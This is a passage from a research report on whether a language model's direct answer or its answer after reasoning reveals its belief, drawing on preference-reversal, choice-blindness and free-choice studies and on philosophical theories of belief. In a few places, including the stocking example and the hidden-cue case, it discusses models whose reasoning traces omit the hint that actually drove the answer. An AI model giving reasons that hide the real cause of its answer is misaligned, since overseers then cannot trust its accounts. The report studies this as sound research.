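Careless answers would also produce reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error could explain these. Suppose people truly prefer the P bet with probability p, whether they are choosing or pricing, and sometimes report the opposite by mistake. Let a be the share of all answers in which people chose the P bet and priced it higher, and d the share in which they did both for the $ bet. Let b be the share in which they chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then, whatever the error rates,

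p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25 for any probability p. The right-hand side was also above 0.25 in the other two experiments. Setting p to 0.5 brings the two sides as close as possible, but it would also make the two kinds of reversal equally common, and they were far from equal.

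One student in the third experiment chose the same P bet over the same $ bet three times in a row. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record that he priced the P bet at 400 points every time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. He consistently favored the P bet when choosing and the $ bet when pricing, much as a model may consistently give one answer directly and a different one after reasoning. Someone with these preferences could lose 150 points each time they bought the $ bet for 550, swapped it for the P bet and sold that for 400. When the experimenters pointed out such inconsistencies to 11 of the students, six soon changed some answers, three changed them only after hearing how they could lose points this way, and two insisted that their original answers were right.

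Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that these reversals happen because people reach the two answers differently. People who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the probabilities. Slovic reports later evidence that supports this explanation, in which reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes or dinners, which are harder to convert into a price.

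Slovic describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the original experiments, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists. They designed a 1979 study to remove these flaws, but the reversals remained. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) had already reported reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet.

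### Giving reasons

These experiments compare two kinds of answer. Other research studies what happens when people explain their answers, which is closer to chain-of-thought.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a stall where shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. People may therefore give a sensible reason that had little to do with their choice, as models do when they follow a hint without mentioning it.

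In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings hardly agreed with the experts' (an average correlation of 0.11), while the ratings of students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well (0.55). Wilson and Schooler argue that the reasons people can put into words are not always the ones that matter, and that people then adjust their opinion to fit the reasons they found.

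Expert ratings may be a poor measure of what a student enjoys, so the jam study can't settle whether giving reasons distorted a real preference. A later study by Wilson and colleagues addresses this better. People who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it weeks later than people who simply chose. This suggests that they already preferred some posters to others, and that reasoning led them to construct an answer that departed from that preference.

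In a 2005 choice blindness experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed the swap, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details, such as earrings, that only the face in front of them had. In a follow-up study, Johansson et al. (2013) conclude that such choices can affect what people prefer later.

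One explanation is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, which holds that people often learn what they like by observing what they do, much as an outsider would, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. Someone holding a photograph they believe they picked has good evidence that they like the face.

### The case for discovered preferences

Plott later defended the opposite view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but don't know them well when they face an unfamiliar task. Their first answers are impulsive and full of mistakes, and practice, feedback and real incentives bring their answers closer to what they want. On this view, preference reversals show only that people have had too little experience with bets.

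Some evidence fits the view that practice helps people discover preferences they already have. According to Slovic, two studies in the 1990s eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But a person who loses money whenever two answers conflict has a reason to make them agree, whether or not they had a preference to discover. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether people would reach the same preferences if they started from different first answers. If practice only teaches consistency, their final preferences should depend on where they started. Similarly, if a model's chain of thought constructs its verdict, the verdict should depend on where the chain of thought started.

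### How a fixed preference can seem to change

Experiments on whether choosing changes preferences have a flaw that makes preferences seem to change when they haven't. In the usual design, which dates to Jack Brehm's work in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Psychologists call the total movement "spread", and for decades they took it as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

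Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, explain the flaw with an experiment on four-year-olds and monkeys. In their version, a child seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, and picks the apple over the banana. The child then chooses between the banana and the cherry. If the first choice changed nothing, the researchers expected the banana to win half the time. But the child probably had a slight order of preference all along, and there are three orders in which the apple beats the banana:

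- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The banana beats the cherry in only one of the three rankings consistent with the child's first choice, so a child whose preferences never change should choose the banana about a third of the time. The children in the experiment chose the rejected item 37% of the time.

Ratings have the same problem. Suppose someone gives two art prints the same rating, but truly likes one of them slightly more, by g points. Ratings are noisy, so the tie was an accident, and the next pair of ratings will differ by g on average. If people usually choose the print they like more, the chosen print will on average get the higher second rating. In an invented example, everyone truly likes one print 1 point more than the other and chooses it 80% of the time. The average spread is then

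0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

although nobody's liking for either print has changed.

To measure how much spread arises this way, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 places when the choice came first and by 1.75 when it came last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing can't have caused the 1.75-place spread, because those students hadn't yet chosen when they ranked the prints. In a second experiment, 100 students made a single choice and expected to keep the print. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came first and 0.94 when it came last, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

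Chen and Risen also offer a proof that fixed preferences always produce positive spread under three mild assumptions: ratings follow preferences, choices follow preferences, and ratings contain some noise. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is false as stated. When the first ratings are far apart, part of the gap is usually noise, so the second ratings tend to be closer together. Most people choose the item they rated higher, so its lead over the rejected item seems to shrink and the spread is negative. They prove that the claim holds when the first ratings are equal. The usual experiments compare items with similar ratings, so the correction doesn't help them much, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that researchers should replace the design.

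Better designs still find some real change in preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe one in which the experimenter decided the choices in advance and led people to believe they had made them, so the choices could not reveal anything about their preferences. People's ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a meta-analysis of studies that avoid the flaw, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman also conclude that the change is real.

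### The same mistake with direct and reasoned answers

A comparison of direct and reasoned answers can go wrong in the same way. In another invented example, a researcher has many yes-or-no questions. With or without reasoning, the model answers "yes" 80% of the time on half of them and 20% of the time on the other half. For each question, the researcher gets a direct answer, then a reasoned answer, then another direct answer in a new conversation. The table sorts the questions by the first two answers.

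| First direct answer | Reasoned answer | Chance that the second direct answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 76% |
| Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| No | No | 24% |

Among questions with the same first direct answer, the second direct answer is more likely to be a given answer if the reasoning reached it. This is because the reasoned answer is a second piece of evidence about which half a question belongs to, just as the child's first choice was evidence about the order of the fruits. The trace can't have influenced the second direct answer, which the model gives in a new conversation without access to the trace.

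The noise correction for flip rates doesn't prevent this, because it works on averages over all questions, while the false effect appears when a researcher sorts questions by the model's answers. Selecting the questions on which reasoning changed the answer, and then studying what else changed, risks the same error.

This problem is easier to fix with models than with people. A researcher can ask the final question twice, once with the trace in the conversation and once in a new conversation without it. Any shift towards the trace's conclusion in the new conversation comes from sorting, and only the extra shift with the trace present is an effect of the trace. Chen and Risen had to approximate this comparison with two groups of people, because researchers can't make people forget their choices.

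### A model as a reader of its own text

Self-perception theory fits a language model well because the model reads its own text as it writes. If it has written that the teammate deserves the credit, it can infer from that sentence what position the text is taking as it continues, much as someone reading another person's argument might predict how it ends.

This is closer to a literal description for a model than for a person. A model's internal states depend only on its weights and the text so far. If a researcher pastes in a paragraph that another model wrote, the states are the same, apart from tiny numerical differences, as if the model had written it itself. A person who writes an argument may remember doubts they left out. A model can carry such doubts forward only to the extent that it would compute them again from the text. It may still notice that a pasted passage is unlikely to be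 its own, because it can compare the words with those it would have predicted.

Bem's condition about weak feelings also has a parallel in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, where models that were unsure of their direct answers followed another model's trace more often than models that were confident.

A person who talks themselves into liking a job may still like it next week, but a model keeps an answer it reached by reasoning only while that reasoning remains in the conversation. A new sample starts from the same weights and the same question as before, so any preference that reasoning constructs lasts for a single conversation. Training is the exception, since developers who train a model on its own reasoning traces may turn conclusions it once reached by chance into a habit.

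Repeating a question is also more informative with a model than with a person, because the model forgets its earlier answers. People who give the same answer twice may only be remembering the first and trying to be consistent. If a model gives the same answer in twenty separate traces, it can't be remembering earlier ones, so the agreement must come from the weights and the question.

### Patience, essays and diagnoses

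*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) compares the preferences that models state with and without an explanation. Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens of play money in one month and a larger sum later, such as 2,000 tokens in 13 months. The direct prompt included the sentence "There is no need to explain your choice". The other prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision, and they ran it in 22 languages with 63 combinations of delay and interest, for 13,860 samples in all.

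When GPT-3.5 answered directly, its choices depended only on the delay, not on the size of the later reward. GPT-4's direct choices did depend on the size, but were much less patient than people's in comparable studies. Explaining its decision first made GPT-4 more patient, though still less patient than people. Reasoning therefore brought its preferences closer to people's, whereas it moved the students' opinions of jam away from the experts'.

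It is unclear whose preferences these were. The prompt told the model to act as a survey participant, but GPT sometimes replied that as an AI it had no preferences. To prevent this, Goli and Singh replaced its first reply with one they had written, in which it agreed to take part. This method works well for simulating survey answers. As a measure of belief, it leaves out every case in which the model would have denied having a preference, and the patience it records may exist only because of the fabricated reply. Both models are also from 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

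Lehr and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort thought to make people change their attitudes to match their actions. They had the model write an essay praising or criticising Vladimir Putin, then asked what it thought of him. Its opinion moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when the prompt presented the choice of which essay to write as the model's own. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists often explain by dissonance.

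A simpler explanation of the first result is that, if the essay is still in the conversation, the model is continuing a text that has just argued for a position, and it can stay consistent with that position without any discomfort. The effect of free choice is harder to explain this way, but it might arise because the model writes more enthusiastically when told that it may choose. A researcher could check this by swapping the essays written under each instruction and asking for the opinion again. If the larger shift follows the essay, its wording is responsible, whereas a shift that follows the instruction means the model is responding to the suggestion that it chose freely, as the theory requires. The model may also refuse to write some essays when given the choice, and leaving out those samples would bring back the selection problem that Chen and Risen describe.

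The most direct evidence on how a reasoning trace affects a stated belief comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each of 30 cases of each kind, they had a model write five separate reasoning traces, then sampled five probabilities after each trace. This gave 750 answers per model for each kind of question.

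If the prefix made no difference, two answers that continue from the same prefix would be no more alike than two that continue from different ones. Smolin and Wilder measure the difference with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is the variance between prefixes for the same case and V_within is the variance among answers from the same prefix. An ICC of 0 means that the prefix has no effect, and 1 means that it settles the answer. The typical figure was about 0.5, so about half of the variation in a model's answers to one case came from which reasoning it happened to have written.

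This design avoids the selection problem because the weights and the case are identical in every run, and the researchers didn't sort the prefixes by the answers that followed. The text must therefore cause the clustering, which random noise around one fixed belief can't produce.

The ICC doesn't measure the size of the prefix's effect. If the averages for five prefixes had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and so did the answers within each prefix, the ICC would be 0.5. It would be the same if both standard deviations were half a percentage point, but then the prefix would hardly matter. The clustering may also come partly from copying. The prompt for the prefix asked how likely the event was without asking for a number, so the reasoning could already contain a phrase such as "quite unlikely", which the later answers converted into similar probabilities.

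Clustering also doesn't distinguish construction from inference. One of the patients is a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. A prefix that focuses on his age should lead to a higher probability than one that focuses on the conditions he doesn't have, though each reviews part of the real evidence. A longer trace might consider both and reach the same figure from either prefix. The study also has no direct answers to compare, because the prompts for the final answers asked for reasoning too.

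Another part of the study is evidence that a belief persists between conversations. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases per domain, and tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the most capable models it could. Predictions based on one group of answers correctly ranked pairs of cases on the other answers 80–95% of the time. Separate conversations share only the weights and the case, so something common to all of them guided the answers. The chain of thought apparently moved the probability around a level that the case had largely set.

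They also ran a test similar to Lichtenstein and Slovic's, describing the same decision in three equivalent ways. For example, a model should recommend screening a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet on the disease would win 4 points or lose 1. The probability at which Gemma 3 4B switched to "yes" depended on the description, and models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison. So at least one recent model, when it reasons first, largely avoids an inconsistency that people show. The test used questions of fact, though, and the result may not hold for questions of taste or morality.

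### Starting from a trace the model did not write

The choice blindness experiments suggest a way to separate construction from discovery. The researcher gives a model the beginning of a trace that it did not choose and observes whether it continues to the answer it would usually give. For the dilemma about the teammate's credit, the test could work like this:

1. Sample many direct answers and many complete traces.
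2. Take some traces that end in "tell the manager" and some that end in "keep quiet", and cut each off before it gives a verdict.
3. Give these half-traces to the model at random in new conversations, along with similar ones from other models.
4. Let the model finish each half-trace many times, and record its answers.

With A for "tell the manager", the researcher can then calculate the pull of the text:

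pull = P(A | half-trace towards A) − P(A | half-trace towards B)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| What reasoning does | Direct answer is A | After a half-trace towards A | After a half-trace towards B | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovers a settled preference | 60% | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Constructs one | 60% | 95% | 10% | 85 points |

The direct answer is 60% in both cases. In the first, the model would have a settled view that it hasn't yet found, and in the second it would have no settled view. Because the researcher samples new endings, a half-trace with no influence has a pull of zero, however the original trace ended.

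If a half-trace strongly shifts a model's answer, that doesn't prove the model built its preference while answering, because a good argument should also change the answer of a model that reasons well. The researcher can include half-traces containing a mistake that the model can identify when asked about it separately. A model that is working something out should correct the mistake, while one that only keeps its text consistent should build on it. Half-traces from other models also need a control, because their unfamiliar style may weaken their effect. Comparing them with half-traces from the model's own earlier runs would show by how much.

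Two experiments come close to this test. Kou and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an opening sentence that changed how it read "some" in certain cases, but most of its readings stayed literal. Cox and colleagues edited reasoning traces to imply the opposite answer, which changed far fewer answers about social acceptability than about anachronisms. If models constructed their moral judgments from whatever text came before, the answers about social acceptability should have changed more often. But the models were answering from finished traces, so they may have changed answers only by copying the trace's conclusion, or kept them because the edit was unconvincing.

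## Which of the two answers counts as a belief

Even if a model forms its verdict only while reasoning, the verdict could be a belief once formed, since people often form new beliefs by thinking. So a researcher who knows how a trace produced an answer still can't tell whether that answer or the direct one shows what the model believes. That depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have several theories, nearly all of them developed for people.

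### Occurrent and dispositional belief

A belief is occurrent while someone is thinking it and dispositional the rest of the time. Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. Harry seldom has the thought but holds the belief all along, just as salt is soluble even in a dry jar. H. H. Price made the same point in his Gifford Lectures, where he said he had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC without thinking about it all that time.

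A model computes nothing between requests, so any belief it has at those times must be dispositional. On the traditional dispositional theory, someone who believes P tends to agree that P, to be surprised if P turns out false, to accept Q when shown that P implies Q, and to rely on P when making plans. Direct and reasoned answers both test the tendency to agree, but under different conditions. The theory counts a failure to agree as evidence against belief only in the right circumstances, for example when the person understands the language and is physically able to reply. For a model, the dispute is about whether having to answer without first writing out any reasoning is a normal circumstance or an obstacle. It is an obstacle when the question involves forty card shuffles, but hardly when it is about the capital of France.

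People face a similar obstacle in exams. Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, discuss Kate, who has memorised the year Queen Elizabeth died and is asked for it on a history test. Before she can recall it, the teacher announces that one minute is left, and she panics. In the usual version, she writes the right year but feels that she is guessing. Colin Radford used a case like this in 1966 to argue that a person can know something without believing it. Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does have the belief dispositionally, and their surveys found that people's judgments fit this view when the question makes the dispositional sense clear.

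If they are right, failing to produce a fact at once is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe it. This would apply to the facts that Calderon and colleagues' models had stored but could recall only with thinking turned on. But the comparison is limited, because Kate will be able to give the date tomorrow, once her panic has passed. A model that can't recall a fact directly will probably fail again, since its failure has no temporary cause.

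Palermos rejects dispositional beliefs and holds that we can believe things only in the present. On that view, a model's direct answer and its reasoned answer could each express a belief the model has when it gives that answer, but there would be no earlier belief for either to report.

### Having a belief and being ready to form one

In a 1994 paper, Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from mere dispositions to believe. Someone who learned the date of a battle at school has a dispositional belief about it, which they need only call to mind. Someone who has never wondered whether a giraffe would fit in a phone box has no belief about it, only a disposition to form one if asked. Similarly, a computer can display a number it has stored or one it must first calculate. Audi also separated the state of believing something from the act of forming the belief, according to *How We Choose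 our Beliefs*.

Others define belief more broadly. A person who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, though nobody stores all these facts separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Daniel Dennett that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they explicitly believe. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so the proposal gives no sharp boundary between what people implicitly believe and what they could merely work out.

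A model's implicit beliefs probably shouldn't be defined as whatever it can derive in a single forward pass, before it writes anything. That definition would count "the solar system has fewer than nine planets" as a belief, but not the order of the cards after forty shuffles. But a row of dots before the answer sometimes lets a model derive more, and it would be odd if the dots gave it new beliefs.

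Audi's own distinction requires a difference between retrieving an answer and producing one, but a model's weights contain no list of sentences to retrieve. The model computes "Paris" afresh each time. Frise (2018) argues in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* that human memory doesn't store a list of sentences either. It keeps the gist of what we learn and mixes it with what we already know. When we recall something, the wording of the question and our recent thoughts change the content again. He concludes that if belief requires a stored copy of its content, people have only the beliefs currently active in their minds. If a belief is instead a set of dispositions, people have as many beliefs as we thought. So the fact that a model reconstructs its answers doesn't by itself show that it lacks beliefs, unless people lack them too.

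Frise also warns against saying that we already believe whatever memory could help us think, because memory could help us think many things that have never occurred to us. The same objection applies to saying that a model already believes answers it could reach only by reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues' test for whether a model has encoded a fact gives a rough way to apply Audi's distinction. If the model can complete the training passage that contains the fact without thinking first, a correct answer after chain-of-thought probably retrieves something it already had. If a sum appears nowhere in the training data, there is no such passage to complete, so the model must form the belief.

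Robert Stalnaker holds that the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which the belief is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible situation, so anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 seems to believe every correct sum already. Stalnaker tries to avoid this result by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, though few philosophers follow him.

### Quick reactions and considered views

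Dan Sperber distinguished intuitive from reflective beliefs in the 1990s. Intuitive beliefs come mostly from perception and automatic inference, and people treat them as plain facts. People hold reflective beliefs because other beliefs support them. For example, someone may accept that E = mc² because physicists do, without understanding it. Both kinds are beliefs, so when a model's direct and reasoned answers differ, the first might express an intuitive belief and the second a reflective one. The distinction fits language models awkwardly, because they learn nearly everything from what people wrote rather than from perception. But a model that immediately answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France isn't relying on an argument or an authority, so in practice the fact works like an intuitive belief.

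Tamar Gendler's term "alief" covers automatic, associative reactions, such as the trembling of a visitor on a glass walkway over a canyon who believes it is safe. A direct answer could be a similar reaction if the model merely associates a word in the question with the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts aliefs with genuine beliefs, which respond to evidence. This gives a test that doesn't depend on how quickly the model answers. Suppose the prompt contains a reliable report that France has moved its capital to Lyon. If the model's direct answer changes to Lyon, it passes the test. An answer can fail the test even when a long chain of thought supports it, if no evidence would change the answer.

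Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* (2004) distinguishes two levels of belief in a person. Basic beliefs come in degrees, work without our awareness, and are largely dispositions. Upper-level beliefs are conscious and all-or-nothing, and we form them by committing ourselves to using a claim as a premise when we reason. The probabilities a model gives the options before its chain-of-thought resemble basic beliefs. The conclusion of the chain-of-thought resembles an upper-level belief if the model goes on using it as a premise. A researcher could check this by asking the model that said "tell the manager" to draft the message. If the draft leaves out who did the work, the model had not committed itself to that conclusion.

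Philosophers also distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a matter as settled for some practical purpose. In an example from Michael Bratman, a man believes that his ladder is stable but doesn't accept this until he has checked, because a fall would be serious. A cautious answer after reasoning may reflect what the model will accept when a mistake would be serious, and the direct answer may be closer to what it believes.

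### Answering by thinking about the question

Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world rather than examine your own mind, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. Richard Moran explains it in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) by saying that answering such a question is partly a matter of making up your mind. If Evans and Moran are right, reasoning before answering is an ordinary way to say what you believe.

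Research on honesty in models already relies on something like transparency. Ren and colleagues ask models neutral questions about the subject, as Evans would recommend, rather than about the models' internal states.

Nishi Shah and David Velleman argued in 2005 that "do I believe this?" can be a question about what I already think or about what to think. To answer the first question, they say, I should ask myself whether the claim is true and notice what comes to mind without reasoning, because reasoning might change the belief I want to discover. This is much like a model giving a direct answer. On their account, the two answers needn't conflict, since the direct answer concerns the model's belief before the chain-of-thought and the reasoned answer concerns its belief afterwards.

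A direct readout meant to capture existing beliefs should include "don't know" as an option, but many experiments don't offer it. When someone asks me where the cards are after forty shuffles, nothing comes to mind, and I can say so. A model that must output one of four letters has to pick one even if it has no belief about the answer.

### Four cases in which the answers differ

Each of these cases is a stylised version of one from earlier in the report:

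- A recalled fact: the model can't say directly where a band first played, but names the right club after a trace.
- A long calculation: the model guesses wrongly where the cards are after forty shuffles, and gets it right after a trace.
- A moral dilemma: the model says "keep quiet" about the teammate's credit directly and "tell the manager" after a trace.
- A hidden cue: the model normally says that the place to find magazines is a bookshop, with or without a trace. When the prompt says that a professor favours "train station", it chooses that after a trace that never relies on him.

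The table shows which answer best reveals the model's belief on each view.

| View | Recalled fact | Long calculation | Moral dilemma | Hidden cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi: stored belief or readiness to believe | Reasoned | Neither, as there was no belief before the trace | No verdict | Answer without the hint |
| Sperber: intuitive and reflective belief | Reasoned | Reasoned | Both, as two kinds of belief | No verdict |
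| Gendler: belief and alief | No verdict | Reasoned | Whichever responds to evidence | Depends on why the hint worked |
| Frankish: two levels | Reasoned | Reasoned, if the model goes on using it | Both, at different levels | Both, at different levels |
| Evans and Moran: transparency | Reasoned | Reasoned | Reasoned | Reasoned |
| Shah and Velleman: what one already thinks | Direct | Direct, with "don't know" allowed | Direct | Direct, without the hint |

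For the recalled fact, most views favour the reasoned answer. Shah and Velleman's method would show no belief. This seems wrong if the model can complete the passage that contains the fact, because the model then had some information about the club before it produced the trace. Their method works better for opinions, which reasoning can change, than for facts that are hard to recall.

For the calculation, the views differ mainly on when the belief began. Each is compatible with the model believing the final order once it has worked it out, and none requires counting the first guess as a belief.

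The dilemma divides them most. Audi's distinction doesn't help because the model may have retrieved neither answer. If it forms one view when asked directly and another after a chain-of-thought, it has two conflicting dispositions to believe. Gendler's condition at least suggests an experiment, in which a researcher adds to the dilemma that the manager already knows who did the work and sees which answer changes sensibly. But both answers might respond to the evidence, and then her condition wouldn't resolve the conflict.

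With the hidden cue, "train station" could still be a belief even though the trace didn't give the real cause. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, who mostly chose the stockings on the right, presumably believed that those were the best and were wrong only about why they thought so. Transparency, too, concerns only what a person believes, not where the belief came from. The model's answer is more than an alief if the model weighed the professor's opinion as evidence, which would be sensible even if the trace left it out. To check, a researcher could add to the prompt that the professor is usually wrong about shops. If the model still chose "train station", it was probably just associating his name with that answer.

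It also matters whose belief the researcher is asking about. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is the weights together with a particular conversation text. "Bookshop" is then a belief of the model, and "train station" is at most a belief of an instance that has read the professor's opinion. To test how much the difference matters, they predicted a model's decisions about a case from the probabilities it stated, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the decisions and probabilities came after the same reasoning trace. They usually had some success even across different traces, so instances of one model share much of what they believe.

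### If language models have no beliefs

Some researchers would reject every cell in the table. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewarded with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but tracking the truth helped them do so, and it may help a network predict text in the same way. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models do, and think talk of belief would not be very useful if no internal state meets their standards.

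The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. No physical line crosses the Congo, but calling the country equatorial still tells us something true about it. If a belief is likewise a useful summary of how a system behaves, the choice between the direct answer and the answer after chain-of-thought would still matter, and the better measure would be the one that summarises the behaviour better.

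### Belief and action

Many philosophers would say the same of beliefs in the full sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes beliefs as states that typically lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true, and as fixed points in deliberation. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that cases where people's words and actions conflict force a choice, because the links with speech and action can't both be part of what belief is. He opposes the view that speech comes first. For a model, this suggests that neither answer deserves special trust just because the model states it, and that the readout that best predicts what the model does should count as its belief.

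Action is an imperfect guide to belief, because it also depends on what the agent wants. Someone who expects rain and likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Price, in *The Dispositional Analysis* from the Gifford Lectures, added that we use our beliefs as premises in all kinds of inference, not only practical ones. Researchers can therefore also test a model's inferences. If a model believes that a band first played at a certain club, it should also correctly answer questions that depend on that fact, such as which city the band first played in.

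A more serious problem with using a model's actions to identify its beliefs is that a model can act with or without reasoning first. An agent that reasons before each step will tend to do what its reasoned answers recommend, while a model that must choose in one pass will act on something like its direct answers. The answers collected under the same condition as the action will probably predict it best, but that would show only that the conditions matched, not which answer was the belief.

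Direct and reasoned answers should each be tested on how well they predict the model's decisions both with and without reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that direct answers predict 90% of the decisions a model makes without reasoning and 60% of those it makes with reasoning, while reasoned answers predict 62% and 91%. Neither kind of answer is the better measure overall, and the model has two sets of dispositions. If reasoned answers instead predicted 88% of the decisions made without reasoning and 91% of those made with it, they would be the better measure of a single belief behind both kinds of decision.

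Smolin and Wilder have most of the tools for such a test. They measured how much of the predictive power of their inferred degree of belief they could recover from a single question asking the model for a probability. They recovered over 90% of it in the best models but much less in weak ones. When trained on two decision domains and tested on the third, their method still predicted the strongest models' choices well. But their experiments don't compare probabilities given directly with probabilities given after reasoning, so they can't settle which readout to use.

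### In-between beliefs

Perhaps the model is somewhere between believing "tell the manager" and not believing it. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if she thought otherwise. He argues that her belief is in between, so neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. Following Gilbert Ryle, he holds that people show a belief in many ways. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, for example, says so without hesitation, agrees with others who say it and objects to those who deny it. When someone has some of these tendencies but not others, a plain yes or no is an incomplete description of what she believes.

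For the dilemma, an in-between state seems the most accurate description, but it is useful only if the researcher also reports which conditions produce which answer. It would change how researchers count lies, because Ren and colleagues' "no belief" category groups a model that consistently leans one way when answering directly and the other way after reasoning with a model that answers at random. Disagreement between the two answers isn't enough to show an in-between state, since the answers must also follow a pattern, and guesses about forty shuffles don't.

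Not everyone accepts that mixed behaviour makes for in-between beliefs. *Against dispositionalism* argues that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, defined by the general laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also criticise Schwitzgebel's account. If beliefs are stored representations, a model may give mixed answers because, for instance, it has stored "one should own up" but uses it only when the trace brings it up.

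Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that we attribute beliefs to make sense of behaviour, and that two incompatible sets of attributions may do this equally well, in which case there is no fact about which set is correct. On their view, if "the model believes in owning up but answers carelessly" and "the model believes in keeping quiet but talks itself out of it" predicted its behaviour equally well, more testing wouldn't settle which description is right.

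### Standards for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein judge whether a representation inside a language model counts as a belief by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which comes in degrees. They propose looking inside the network partly because the usual ways of getting people to reveal their beliefs don't work on models. A person offered a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true shows which they find more likely by choosing, but a model can't collect the dollar. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number in the network and start each conversation from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein don't discuss direct and reasoned answers, but the same standards can be applied to both.

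Accuracy means being right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. It favours answers after chain-of-thought on calculations and hard-to-recall facts. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict this test to settled questions with known answers, so it doesn't apply to the dilemma. They also don't require accuracy on every subject, since a believer can be wrong about many things.

Coherence includes giving the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing, and giving consistent verdicts on "P", "not P" and "P and Q". The paraphrase experiments showed that reasoned answers are not always more coherent than direct ones. Looking inside the network doesn't guarantee coherence either. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%,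 even after some extra training on negations. The probes had picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the original data.

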